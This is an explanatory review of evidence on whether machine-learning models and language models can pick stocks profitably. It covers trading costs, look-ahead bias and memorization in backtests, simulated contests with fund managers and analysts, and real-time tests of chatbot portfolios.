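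Avramov and his co-authors did find that signals from deep learning (neural networks with several layers) remained profitable in recent years and on the buying side of the portfolio. The buying side matters most to ordinary funds, which seldom sell short. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the short side earned almost nothing after 2000.

### What trading costs leave

The neural networks' portfolios changed quickly. Each month, purchases and sales together came to between 110% and 130% of the money on one side of the portfolio. Suppose a strategy has a gross alpha of 0.80% a month and trades worth 120% of the portfolio. If each dollar traded costs 0.30%, then

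0.80% − 1.20 × 0.30% = 0.44%

remains. If each dollar costs 0.70%, the bill is 0.84% and the strategy loses 0.04% a month. The break-even cost is 0.67%.

The real-time study shows how much turnover affects returns after costs. In the 2023 draft, trading costs reduced the return on accounting signals from 0.95% to 0.73% a month with equal sums in each share, and from 0.40% to 0.25% with holdings weighted by company size. With equal sums, the strategy based on past returns earned more before costs, at 1.38% a month, but lost 0.97% a month after costs.

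Researchers disagree about how much a dollar of trading costs. In 2016, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov estimated costs from the effective spread, the gap between the price an investor gets and the midpoint of the quoted prices. They found that costs reduce returns most for strategies with high turnover. Two years later, Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz published the more optimistic study mentioned earlier, based on a large private record of an institution's actual trades. They found that costs were lower and that the strategies could absorb more money. The spread is a reasonable guide to the cost of a small order placed at once, but it leaves out the price movement that a large order causes. The institution's record includes that movement, but it reflects one firm's way of trading, and a less patient firm would probably pay more. Zhu and Cai conclude that neither study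 justifies a single cost figure for everyone, because costs depend on the size and urgency of the orders.

Growth in the fund's size alone can raise the trading cost in the example from 0.30% to 0.70%. *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (Jensen, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) bases its cost formula on the lower estimates from Frazzini and his co-authors. Under the formula, an order equal to 1% of a share's daily trading volume costs 0.1% of the order's value, and that percentage rises in proportion to the order's size. For a share with $500 million of daily trading, a $15 million order costs 0.30% and a $35 million order costs 0.70%. If the fund grew to a little over twice its size, the strategy in the example would go from a good profit to a small loss.

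Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, corrected for both hindsight and trading costs. They began with nine models and up to 320 published signals in a typical backtest starting in 2000. Allowing the models to use a signal only after its publication lowered the average return by 46 basis points a month. Excluding the years before 2005, when trading was less efficient, reduced it by another 34 basis points, and trading costs reduced it by another 23. Together, these adjustments lowered performance by about 57%.

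The best of the nine models, a neural network designed to carry information forward from earlier months, still had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84 after costs. But nobody could have known in 2005 which model would do best, and most of the others had a Sharpe ratio no higher than the market's over the same years.

Azevedo and colleagues present their result as contradicting that of Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, but the disagreement seems smaller than they suggest. Both teams found that profits shrink under realistic conditions and that some profit survives in recent years.

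### Training with costs built in

Training a program only to forecast next month's return does not reward it for finding signals that last. It can rely on patterns that vanish within weeks, so the portfolio has to trade constantly to follow them. Azevedo and colleagues tried to fix this afterwards with simple rules. Holding positions for two months helped every model, but by an average of only seven basis points a month, because slower trading also lost some of the gains.

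Jensen and colleagues instead changed what the program learns. Their method skips the forecast and chooses the holdings directly, looking for those that would have scored highest on

score = return after trading costs − 5 × variance of return

where the 5 sets how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The program learns to move gradually towards a target portfolio and to give more weight to signals that last. Last month's price reversals lose importance, while value and the quality of a company's business gain it.

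The test covered large American companies from 1981 to 2020. It modeled an investor whose wealth grew with the market and reached $10 billion by the end. The table compares three ways of using machine learning.

| Method | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs | Trades per month, as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the top tenth by forecast, short the bottom tenth | 1.10 | −11.87 | 260% |
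| Forecast first, then limit trading in a second step | 1.36 | 1.11 | 61% |
| Train with costs built in | 1.43 | 1.38 | 32% |

The −11.87 shows how badly the standard academic portfolio suits a very large fund. Its trading costs came to 197% of capital a year, or about 6% of every dollar traded. Under the cost formula, a cost that high implies orders worth around 60% of a day's trading in a share, far more than any sensible manager would attempt. The formula also makes the percentage cost proportional to the size of the fund, so the standard portfolio, which earned 17% a year before costs, would have broken even at roughly $860 million. Even with the lower estimates of trading costs, the same forecasts could have been profitable for a small fund and ruinous for a large one.

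The 1.38 also needs some caution, because the program used 115 characteristics drawn from later research, which gave it the same kind of hindsight that Li and colleagues set out to remove. Its bought and shorted holdings together averaged 3.6 times the investor's capital, but the cost formula covers only the effect of orders on prices and leaves out the fees for borrowing shares. The comparison between the three methods is more reliable than any single figure, since all three had the same hindsight and faced the same costs. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Machine Learning Meets Markowitz*, that choosing the portfolio in a single step did better than forecasting first.

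### What a test without a human opponent can show

None of these studies compared its models with human investors. Gu and colleagues compared neural networks with linear regression, and Li and colleagues compared one set of inputs with another. Such backtests can show that past data contained useful information, which method extracted the most of it, and how high trading costs could rise before they wiped out the profit.

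Tests on past prices can also compare a program with the market, with mixed results. The S&P 500 timing strategy beat the index before costs, but most of the models Azevedo and colleagues tested did not beat the market's Sharpe ratio after costs. A strategy with an ordinary Sharpe ratio can still be worth adding to a portfolio if its returns differ from those of the other holdings. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that one of their networks would have raised the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of six common factors from 1.15 to 1.42 after costs.

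Beating the index in a backtest is weak evidence that a program would outperform the people and programs trading today. Such a program appears to beat the average professional investing in large American companies, who trails the index even before fees. But it has advantages that no manager had in 1990. Many of its predictors came from later research, and its methods and computers are newer too. Li and colleagues, for example, ran their neural networks on machines with four terabytes of memory. The shares the program picked were also still mispriced, partly because nobody else was running the same program at the time.

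Human researchers found the 94 characteristics that more than doubled the boosted trees' Sharpe ratio, so they deserve part of the credit for the strongest backtests. A fair comparison with human investors would use the portfolios that managers actually held and give the program only the information available on the same dates.

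## Simulated contests with fund managers and analysts

Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and Chanseok Lee of Stanford University and Miao Liu of Boston College built a program they call an AI analyst, gave it the portfolios that American mutual funds held between 1990 and 2020, and let it change some of the holdings every three months. The managers had earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter per fund. Walsh (2025) reports in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* that the program's changes added $17.1 million to that, for a total of $19.9 million. Over the funds' lifetimes, the changed portfolios beat the managers' own in 93% of cases.

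Dollar alpha is percentage alpha multiplied by fund size. The average fund charged $3.6 million a quarter in fees, as McKenna reports in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager*. If fees were 1% of assets a year, the fund held about $1.4 billion, the managers' alpha was about 0.8% a year, and the program added nearly 5 percentage points. The 600% by which DeHaan says the AI beat managers on average compares the $17.1 million with the $2.8 million, and total returns rose by far less than that.

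The estimate seems to have come down since. Singapore Management University's *The Trading Value of Public Information*, an abstract for a talk by deHaan, describes the same design and years but puts the managers' gains at $2.6 million a quarter and the program's additional gains at $12.7 million. The program outperforms 90% of managers in this version. DeHaan was presenting the work under the new title by March 2026, according to NUS Business School's seminar notice, *The Trading Value of Public Information* (2026). The one-quarter drop in the headline figure does not change the conclusion, but it shows how much the size of the gain depends on the researchers' choices.

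### How the program changed the portfolios

The AI analyst is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. The researchers first trained it on data from 1980 to 1990 to predict later share returns from 170 publicly available variables, including company accounts, analysts' forecasts, credit ratings, interest rates and scores for the tone of earnings calls. They retrained it every year on all the data up to that point and applied it to 3,337 funds, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025).

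Each quarter the program sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. Where a fund held a share that looked weak, the program tried to replace it with a similar one that looked better. It sold the worst holdings and put the money into an index fund. The fund had to keep roughly its original size, level of risk and number of shares. About half the portfolio changed each quarter. The researchers then recorded the result, reset the fund to its manager's actual holdings at that date, and started again.

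Alpha here is measured against a portfolio of shares with similar characteristics. Suppose a fund has $10 million in a share that returns 1% over the quarter, while similar shares return 2%. The holding's alpha is minus $100,000. If the program swaps it for a share that returns 4%, alpha rises to plus $200,000, a gain of $300,000. But if the program moves the money to an index fund that returns 2%, alpha rises to zero, and the program gains $100,000 on the manager without picking a share that beats similar ones.

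DeHaan told McKenna that the program improved most portfolios by making them less risky, replacing holdings it rated poorly with index funds. When the researchers let it choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into index funds. Some of its lead over the managers therefore came from picking fewer shares than they did, which a saver can do without AI. The rest came from real stock picking, at least in the simulation, because a portfolio of only index funds would have had an alpha near zero.

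The portfolios that the program built from scratch did as well as those it built by adjusting the managers' choices, so the managers' research doesn't seem to have helped it much. The most useful variables were simple ones, such as a company's size and the dollar value of trading in its shares. The program's advantage came from combining them in ways that changed with the circumstances.

### A machine from the future

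The AI analyst never placed an order, so its trading costs can only be estimated, although the later abstract describes the program as preserving each fund's costs, style and risk. If it sells half a portfolio and buys replacements each quarter, its trades add up to 100% of the fund's value. At the 0.30% per dollar traded used in the earlier example, those trades would cost 0.30% of the fund each quarter, compared with a gain of roughly 1.2% under the fee assumption above. At 0.70% per dollar, they would cost more than half the gain.

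The quarterly reset makes the estimate harder to trust. A real fund would begin each quarter holding the shares the AI chose three months earlier, and it would pay trading costs to switch to the next set. Those costs would depend on how many of the shares stayed the same.

A second weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody else in the simulation had the tool. Noh told Walsh that if every investor used it, "much of the advantage would go away", and deHaan calls the study a thought experiment. One of deHaan's colleagues compared it to sending the Terminator back to the Wall Street of 1990.

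By Sharpe's arithmetic, if a thousand funds had each made an extra $17.1 million in the same quarter, other investors would have had to do $17.1 billion worse. The result can therefore hold for one fund at a time but not for the industry as a whole. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models what happens to one investor's gain as rivals catch up and prices come to reflect more of their analysis. In the paper's example, the value of upgrading to a more powerful AI falls by 56%, from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money. This theoretical result can't be applied directly to the $17.1 million, but it supports Noh's view that some advantage would remain.

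Like the earlier backtests, the study also gave its program methods that did not yet exist for part of the test period. The statistician Leo Breiman published the random forest in 2001, eleven years into the test. DeHaan and his colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how much profit managers missed by not making full use of public information, not what a fund could have earned by buying software in 1990. They argue that a firm could have hired enough quantitative analysts to do similar work, and that since firms didn't, the missed profit indicates how expensive the work must have been.

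This reply is hard to reconcile with the size of the result. DeHaan suggests that the program did the work of about ten skilled employees. Ten people paid $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, while the simulated gain is $68 million a year for a single fund. A company with twenty funds could have shared the team among them. Managers might have missed this opportunity because they didn't know about it or because, as deHaan also mentions, regulation and office habits slow the adoption of new methods. Alternatively, the simulation may overstate what they could have earned. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

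The simulated contest is still better evidence about human investors than a backtest without a human opponent. It supports the claim that managers overlooked useful public information for thirty years. It is much weaker evidence of what an AI fund would earn now, because many of the fund's competitors also have random forests.

### The trades a model can predict

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained a model to imitate fund managers rather than improve on them, to find out how much of their work is routine. Their data cover 1,706 actively managed American stock funds from 1990 to 2023. For every stock in a fund, the model had to predict whether the manager would buy more, sell some or do nothing over the next quarter. A change of less than 1% in the number of shares, such as a cut from 100,000 to 99,500, counted as doing nothing.

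The model is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. Its inputs cover the eight most recent quarters and include the fund's past holdings, returns and flows of client money, the characteristics of each company, the trading of similar funds, and interest rates. The researchers trained it on five years of a fund's history, tested it on the next two, then moved both periods forward by a quarter and repeated the process.

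The network predicted 71% of decisions correctly, compared with 52% for a naive rule that always predicts each manager's most common action during the training period. It made about 40% fewer errors than the rule. Its accuracy was below 50% for only 11% of managers, compared with 44% under the naive rule.

Even so, predicting 71% of trades amounts to much less than 71% of a manager's job. The model predicts only direction, so selling 2% of a holding and selling all of it count as the same decision. Cohen and colleagues also limited the scoring to shares that the fund had held throughout the previous eight quarters. This excludes decisions to buy a company for the first time, where many managers would say their skill lies.

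Managers who had been in the job longer were easier to predict, with accuracy about 2.4 percentage points higher for every ten extra years. Managers who ran several funds were also more predictable, while those with more of their own money in the fund were less predictable, by about 3 points for each extra $1 million. Accuracy was about 10 points higher for a fund's fiftieth-largest position than for its largest, presumably because managers think hardest about the positions that matter most to their results.

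Cohen and colleagues then sorted the funds into fifths by predictability. Over the next four quarters, the least predictable fifth beat funds in the same category by 0.36%, and the most predictable fifth trailed by 0.42%. The gap of 0.79 percentage points has a t-statistic of 3.05 and hardly changes when the researchers adjust for common investing styles. It also remains after they account for how far each fund's holdings differ from its benchmark, so straying from the index doesn't fully explain the gap.

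The same pattern appears inside individual funds. Cohen and colleagues split the shares in each portfolio by whether the model had correctly predicted the trades in them. The table gives annualized returns, which don't include the funds' fees.

| Measure | Predicted wrongly | Predicted correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 |
| Alpha, three-factor model | 1.90% | 0.80% | 1.10 |
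| Alpha, four-factor model | 2.18% | 1.28% | 0.90 |
| Alpha, five-factor model | 0.62% | −0.46% | 1.08 |

The gap stays close to one percentage point a year under every model, but the level of alpha varies widely. With the five-factor model, even the better holdings earned an alpha of only 0.62% a year, about half of the 1.26% that the average fund in the sample charged in expenses. With the four-factor model, their alpha would have more than covered those expenses. Whether these data show that managers' unpredictable decisions are worth their fees therefore depends on which factor model is used.

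The researchers also ranked shares by how well the model predicted the trades of all the funds that held them. In the following quarter, the least predictable fifth returned 8.7% at an annual rate and the most predictable fifth 4.5%, a difference of 4.2 points before trading costs. An outside investor would also have to wait for funds to publish their holdings before knowing which predictions had failed.

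### Where human skill might lie

Cohen and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of a manager's work:

total trading = routine trading + non-routine trading

Clients used to see only a manager's total trading. A manager with little skill could look busy by making many routine trades, which take little effort, and a skilled one had little reason to put in the extra effort of non-routine work. Once a program can predict the routine trades, clients can subtract them and judge the manager on the rest. On this view, clients shouldn't pay active fees for trading that a cheap program can copy.

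An older study found something similar without machine learning. In *Fund Manager Use of Public Information*, Kacperczyk measured how closely changes in a fund's holdings followed changes in public information. Funds that followed it more closely performed worse, and the managers who appeared skilled were the ones whose decisions an outsider couldn't reconstruct from public data.

This may still be consistent with the results of the AI analyst, which made all its gains from public data. The managers in these studies may have responded to public information in familiar ways that prices already reflected, while the random forest found combinations that few people were using. If so, people who rely on public data are competing where a program is strongest, and they do better with knowledge or judgement that isn't in the data. DeHaan similarly speculates that clever humans will keep a place by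 thinking of strategies nobody has tried.

The evidence for that division of labour is suggestive at best. A trade can be unpredictable without involving judgement. Funds with high turnover or large flows of client money were also harder to predict, and a manager who sells shares because clients are withdrawing their savings isn't showing insight. Unpredictable holdings also tended to be in companies that were growing, spent heavily on research or reported earnings that surprised analysts. Factor models adjust for some of these differences, but others may remain. Other investors may also anticipate predictable trades, which would lower the returns on those trades however much thought went into them.

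The study also does not show that unpredictable managers beat an index fund, because their 0.36% lead is over other active funds in the same category. The average institutional account invested in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 by nearly four times that much, even before fees.

The result is a reason to be cautious about building an AI fund that imitates managers. A program trained to copy what managers usually do will copy their routine decisions best, and the holdings linked to those decisions had lower returns.

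### The dispute over earnings forecasts

Researchers have staged a similar contest with analysts at banks and brokers, whose earnings forecasts are on record with dates attached. Since the company later reports what it earned, it is easy to check who was closer. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2022), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, trained a random forest to forecast earnings and used its forecasts as a benchmark for the analysts. They define an analyst's bias as

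bias = analysts' forecast − machine's forecast

If analysts expect a company to earn $5.00 a share and the program's forecast is $4.60, the analysts look 40 cents too optimistic. On average, analysts were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they forecast.

If investors believe the analysts, they will pay too much for the companies whose forecasts are most biased and be disappointed when the results come in. Betting against those companies had a monthly alpha of 1.54%, or about 20% a year with compounding, and a t-statistic of 5.84. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also reported that the simpler, commonly used linear models failed on new data and forecast less accurately than the analysts. If both findings had held up, they would have been some of the best evidence that machine learning can find profits that people and older statistical methods miss.

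Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, rebuilt the test because its alpha was much larger than earlier studies had found with classical methods. They traced the difference to look-ahead bias. Once they removed it, the alpha disappeared, and other machine-learning models, alone or combined, didn't bring it back. Linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the random forest and produced higher trading profits.

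This kind of timing error is easy to make with earnings forecasts, because each one has at least three dates: the day of the forecast, the end of the financial year, and the day the company announces its results. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a program would have predicted in June 2010, and the training data contain a forecast made in March 2010 for the year ending in December. That row also holds the company's actual earnings, which it announced in February 2011. Although the forecast was made before June, training on the row would give the program the results eight months early. Using the end of the financial year as the cut-off would reduce this gap to the weeks or months before the announcement, but not eliminate it.

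Small leaks like these can create large profits. Share prices react strongly when earnings differ from what analysts expected, so a program with even slight information about coming results will appear to predict which shares are about to fall. The same information improves its forecasts, making it look more accurate than both analysts and linear models. A flexible method such as a random forest may also exploit the leak better than a linear formula, and a researcher could easily mistake that for better analysis of companies.

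The correction by Zhang and colleagues removes the evidence of trading profits, but it doesn't show that analysts forecast well. Comparing their forecasts with reported earnings is enough to show that they are too optimistic on average. It is harder to predict which companies they are most wrong about before the share price has adjusted. On the corrected evidence, machine learning is no better at this than linear models, and the trading strategy based on it earns no more than would be expected for its risks.

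In *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*, Swedroe describes a 2023 study in which machine-learning programs picked portfolios of mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after all costs. Two years later, other researchers repeated the work and found a coding error that had given the programs access to future information.

Both of these results had appeared in leading finance journals before outsiders found the mistakes. DeHaan told Walsh that his team, astonished by its figures, had spent a year searching the data and the model for errors without finding any. That is more checking than most backtests get, but it was done by the people who built the model. The AI analyst's lead would be much more convincing if another team rebuilt the model from the raw data and got a similar number.

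## Stock picks by language models, on past data and in real time

The mistakes that invalidated the results of those two studies were in data and code, where other researchers could find and remove them. With a language model, the information about later events is inside the model. Suppose a researcher gives GPT-4o news from March 2020 and asks which shares to buy. OpenAI trained the model on text up to October 2023, including articles about the shares that rose later in 2020. The model could pick good shares by analysing the news well or by drawing on those articles, and a backtest would show the same profit either way.

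### What the models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much of this material GPT-4o can reproduce. They gave it only the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for the number. For some dates it returned the exact closing level of the S&P 500, and the unemployment rates it gave were accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. It recalled the share prices of prominent companies better than those of obscure ones. The researchers found no recall for dates after October 2023.

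Telling the model to ignore later events does not help. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors asked GPT-4o whether the American economy grew by more than 2.5% in a given quarter, which happened about half the time, and told it to use no information from after 2010. It answered correctly for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For the handful of quarters after its training ended, it was right 40% of the time.

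A researcher who runs a backtest wants the forecast a model would have made if its training had stopped on the day of the simulated trade, but the model has also been trained on later data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that its forecasts can't reveal what the model would have predicted without that data, because any given answer could come from either skill or memory. A bad forecast doesn't prove that the outcome was missing from the training data, since the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know it. Retraining the model to forget doesn't solve the problem, because its answers don't show whether the information has been removed or is still in the model but no longer appears in what it writes.

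The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting, such as judging the tone of a news article. A reader in 2007 might have called an article about the housing market optimistic, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may label it negative. A strategy that trades on that label will then appear to have predicted the crash. Copying a name or a sales figure out of a report is mostly safe, because the right answer doesn't depend on what happened next.

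### Remedies and their limits

Some researchers hide the names of companies. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors did this with transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. They removed every name, place, date and number from one transcript, leaving little more than remarks about production delays, a retail division and design centers. GPT-4o still identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also recognized every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

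Masking can also change the forecast for reasons unrelated to memory. The same researchers cite a study in which a model made better forecasts from anonymized headlines than from the originals, even for years covered by its training text, apparently because its general associations with a company interfered with its analysis of the news.

Another remedy is to train a separate model for each date, using only text that existed by then. Several teams have done this, including He, Lv, Manela and Wu. This removes the problem if the text is dated correctly, but the results apply only to those models, not to the chatbots investors use. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used old commercial models whose training data ended at a known date. They found that information in these models was related to companies' later performance and share returns, beyond what standard valuation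 measures captured.

The simplest remedy is to test an existing model only on the period after its training ended. *MemTrial* (2026) compared results before and after the training cutoff for language models that divide money among asset classes. Before its cutoff, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month on the study's utility score, even with the dates hidden. After the cutoff, it trailed by 0.10 points. Five of the six models with published cutoffs trailed the equal split after their cutoffs. Markets also changed between the two periods, so the drop isn't an exact measure of the effect of memory.

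Tests on data from after a model's training cutoff are necessarily short, and each new model needs a new test. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical check for contamination as an alternative to removing it. Many researchers have neither checked for contamination nor removed it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 published studies and found that none fully documented what its models could have remembered. Of the 16 studies to which the question applied, 11 reported nothing about it. FinMem, a well-known system, used the risk setting that earned the most during the test period. Because of these problems, readers can't tell whether the reported profits are real.

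### Trading on headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, avoided the memory problem by using a version of GPT-4 whose training text ended in September 2021. They tested it on 159,137 pairs of headlines and companies, drawn from news from October 2021 to May 2024. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 to answer as a financial expert whether the headline was good for the company's share price in the short term. They scored a yes as 1, a no as −1 and "unknown" as 0.

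A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a large share buyback. A commercial news-scoring tool rated this as good for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders could no longer expect a buyer to pay extra for their shares.

Most of the price reaction to overnight news happens before the market opens. A portfolio that bought on good scores and sold short on bad ones would have profited from that initial reaction on 93% of days, but an investor who trades after reading the headline is too late. Lopez-Lira and Tang therefore also measured the portfolio's return from the market's open to its close. Over those hours, it made money on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs, of which 0.26 percentage points came from short positions. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.97.

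Trading costs matter a great deal here, because the strategy buys and sells nearly everything every day, on both sides of the portfolio. Its turnover was about 190% a day. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.10% in total,

0.34% − 1.9 × 0.10% = 0.15%

remains. At 0.20% the strategy loses 0.04% a day. The break-even cost is about 0.18% for the purchase and sale together, or 0.09% per dollar traded, less than a third of the 0.30% assumed in the earlier examples. The cumulative return falls from about 700% before costs to just over 100% at a cost of 0.10%. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

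The effect of a score on the following day's return was more than five times as large for small companies as for others. It also depended on the kind of news, since prices adjusted at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results but kept moving after reports of share dealings by company insiders. This could be because some investors are slow to work out what complicated news means, or because traders see the mistake but find it too expensive to correct.

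The strategy weakened over the sample:

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang regard this as suggestive evidence that investors who adopted chatbots traded the profit away. The dates only partly fit that explanation, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the drop from 6.54 to 3.68 came almost entirely before the public could use it. The figures are also imprecise. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1 for the 2022 figure and 1.5 for the last one, so the difference between the two could easily be chance.

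Whatever the cause, little of the strategy's profit was left by 2024. If the portfolio's volatility had not changed, a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 would mean a gain of about 0.14% a day before trading costs. At 0.10% for each purchase and sale, those costs would have been 0.19% a day, more than the gain.

### Chinese shares with the names removed

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Stepfun, tested language models over a longer period without relying on the cutoff. Ten models traded shares of the 300 large companies in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The researchers replaced each company's name with a code and each date with a day number. The models saw only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them, so no text could reveal the companies or dates.

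To test whether the masking worked, the researchers showed ten models the masked data and asked them to identify the shares. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10% of the time, and no model identified both the company and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases.

Masking changed how the models explained their trades. When Stepfun's own model could see company names, it justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai by calling it the leader in liquor, which it could not have learned from the price data. When the names were hidden, it referred only to recent returns, volatility and losses from the last peak. When the researchers withheld the price data, the model still traded if it saw the names, losing a little money, but held cash if it saw only codes.

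In the main test, each model started with one million yuan and could not sell short. Trading costs were 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, and orders went through at the next day's opening price. The table gives the median return over repeated runs. The selection column shows the return left, in percentage points, after subtracting the return common to all the shares and the return from styles such as momentum and volatility.

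| Model | Total return | Stock selection | Turnover, times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | +85.3% | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | +61.0% | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +56.3% | −7.4 | 44 |
| *CSI 300 index* | *+36.9%* | | |
| Step 3.5 Flash | +21.9% | −13.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | −38.5 | 101 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.4% | −43.0 | 73 |
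| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 | 85 |

For Qwen, the breakdown is

41.8 (all shares) + 29.2 (styles) − 0.7 (selection) = 70.3

The total is lower than 85.3 because it is an average over runs and appears to add up daily returns without compounding them. Nearly all of Qwen's lead over the index came from holding the kinds of shares that were rising. Language models in general favored volatile shares that had recently moved a lot, while the conventional machine-learning models that Zhu and colleagues ran alongside them preferred less volatile ones. The best of these earned 86.6%, about the same as Qwen, and its largest loss from a peak was 7%, compared with Qwen's 24%.

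From these results, Klement (2026) draws the conclusion in his title, *AI cannot pick stocks*. He notes that half the models trailed the index, and that after removing their accidental exposure to styles, the best selection result is a "tiny" 0.2% and all the others are negative. He adds that Qwen's information ratio of 0.48 against the index, in a test of only about 2.3 years, gives a t-statistic of just 0.7. That would be weak evidence of skill even for a single model chosen in advance, and it is weaker still for Qwen because it was the best of ten.

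His title claims more than the experiment supports, though. The models had no news, company accounts or analysts' reports, so the test left out the kind of reading that language models do best. Some of the negative figures also seem to reflect trading costs more than bad picks. The four models with the worst selection were the four that traded most. Turning a portfolio over 100 times a year costs between 10% and 20% of its value, depending on whether turnover counts purchases and sales separately. The totals match returns after costs, which suggests that the breakdown counts those costs as poor selection. An investor loses the money either way, but a limit on trading might fix the problem without a better model.

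### Picks recorded in advance

In a prospective test, the model can read anything. Two teams ran such tests on American shares and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) tested a leading American chatbot, which they don't name, on the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large American companies. After the market closed each day, starting in April 2025, they asked it to search the web and rate each company from −5 to +5. They then calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated shares at the next morning's opening price, with more money in the larger companies, and holding them until the morning after.

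By January 2026 this paper portfolio had gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After adjustment for six factors, its alpha was 0.184% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46. Only shares at the very top of the ranking outperformed. Those ranked around 100th did no better than expected, and the lowest-rated did not do reliably worse. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is clear and consistent across websites, while managers and enthusiasts on social media obscure bad news.

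The headline study found the reverse, with the short side earning most of the profit. It included many small companies, whose shares are harder to sell short, so their prices may take longer to reflect bad news. Professional traders can act on bad news about Russell 1000 companies within minutes.

The tables in Chen and Pu's paper give a higher alpha than the text, 0.334% a day (t-statistic 2.96), and a higher Sharpe ratio, 3.23 rather than 2.43. Chen and Pu update their results continuously, so the text and tables may come from different versions. The text's lower figures fit the 50% gain better, because the average daily return in the tables would compound to about 75% over the 158 trading days they cover.

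Even the lower alpha may be too high. The portfolio beat the index by an average of roughly 0.1% a day. The alpha is larger because the portfolio's estimated beta is only about 0.3, which is strangely low for 20 large, fast-growing companies. The estimate may be low because the portfolio's returns run from one morning to the next, while standard factor returns run from one market close to the next. If Chen and Pu used the standard factors, the two sets of returns overlap for only part of each day, and the regression would underestimate how closely the portfolio follows the market. With a beta of 1, the alpha would be about half as large.

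Trading costs seem to be a smaller problem. The portfolio replaced 57% of its holdings each day, so its daily purchases and sales totaled about 115% of its value. The gap between buying and selling prices for these shares was under two basis points, which puts the cost at around one basis point a day. The strategy would break even at a cost of 16 basis points per dollar traded. A small investor could stay below that, but a large fund buying the same 20 shares every morning would push up their opening prices.

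In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) also collected daily recommendations in advance, but they asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the kind of question an ordinary saver might ask. ThinkAdvisor, a news site for financial advisers, reports that one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings, mostly large technology companies, and kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies in the portfolios appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company, and the portfolios left out many sectors of the economy.

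These portfolios also beat the S&P 500, but Carlin and colleagues found no statistically significant abnormal return, whether they held the first portfolio unchanged or let the model manage it.

| | Chen and Pu | Carlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate every company in the index | Recommend a portfolio for a household |
| Who chooses the holdings | The researchers, from the top ratings | The model |
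| Holding period | One day | Long-term, or until the model changes the portfolio |
| Raw return | Above the Russell 1000 | Above the S&P 500 |
| Risk adjustment | Regression on six factors | Comparison with shares of similar size, value and momentum |
| Abnormal return | 0.184% a day (t = 2.46) | Not statistically significant |

### How both results can hold

Both teams ended up with about 20 shares. One asked a chatbot for a portfolio, and a chatbot answers that request with companies that appear often in its training text. The other asked about each of a thousand companies separately and ranked them. This meant looking up obscure companies too, so one that had good news that afternoon could reach the top 20, though an open question would probably never have produced it.

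The holding period also matters. In the headline study, prices drifted in the direction of the news for only a day or two. A portfolio that changes every morning can profit from this drift repeatedly, while one that holds the same shares for months can do so at most once. According to Chen and Pu's text, the Sharpe ratio of their top 20 also fell over longer periods, from 2.43 with next-day ratings to 1.22 with next-week ratings and 0.49 with next-month ratings.

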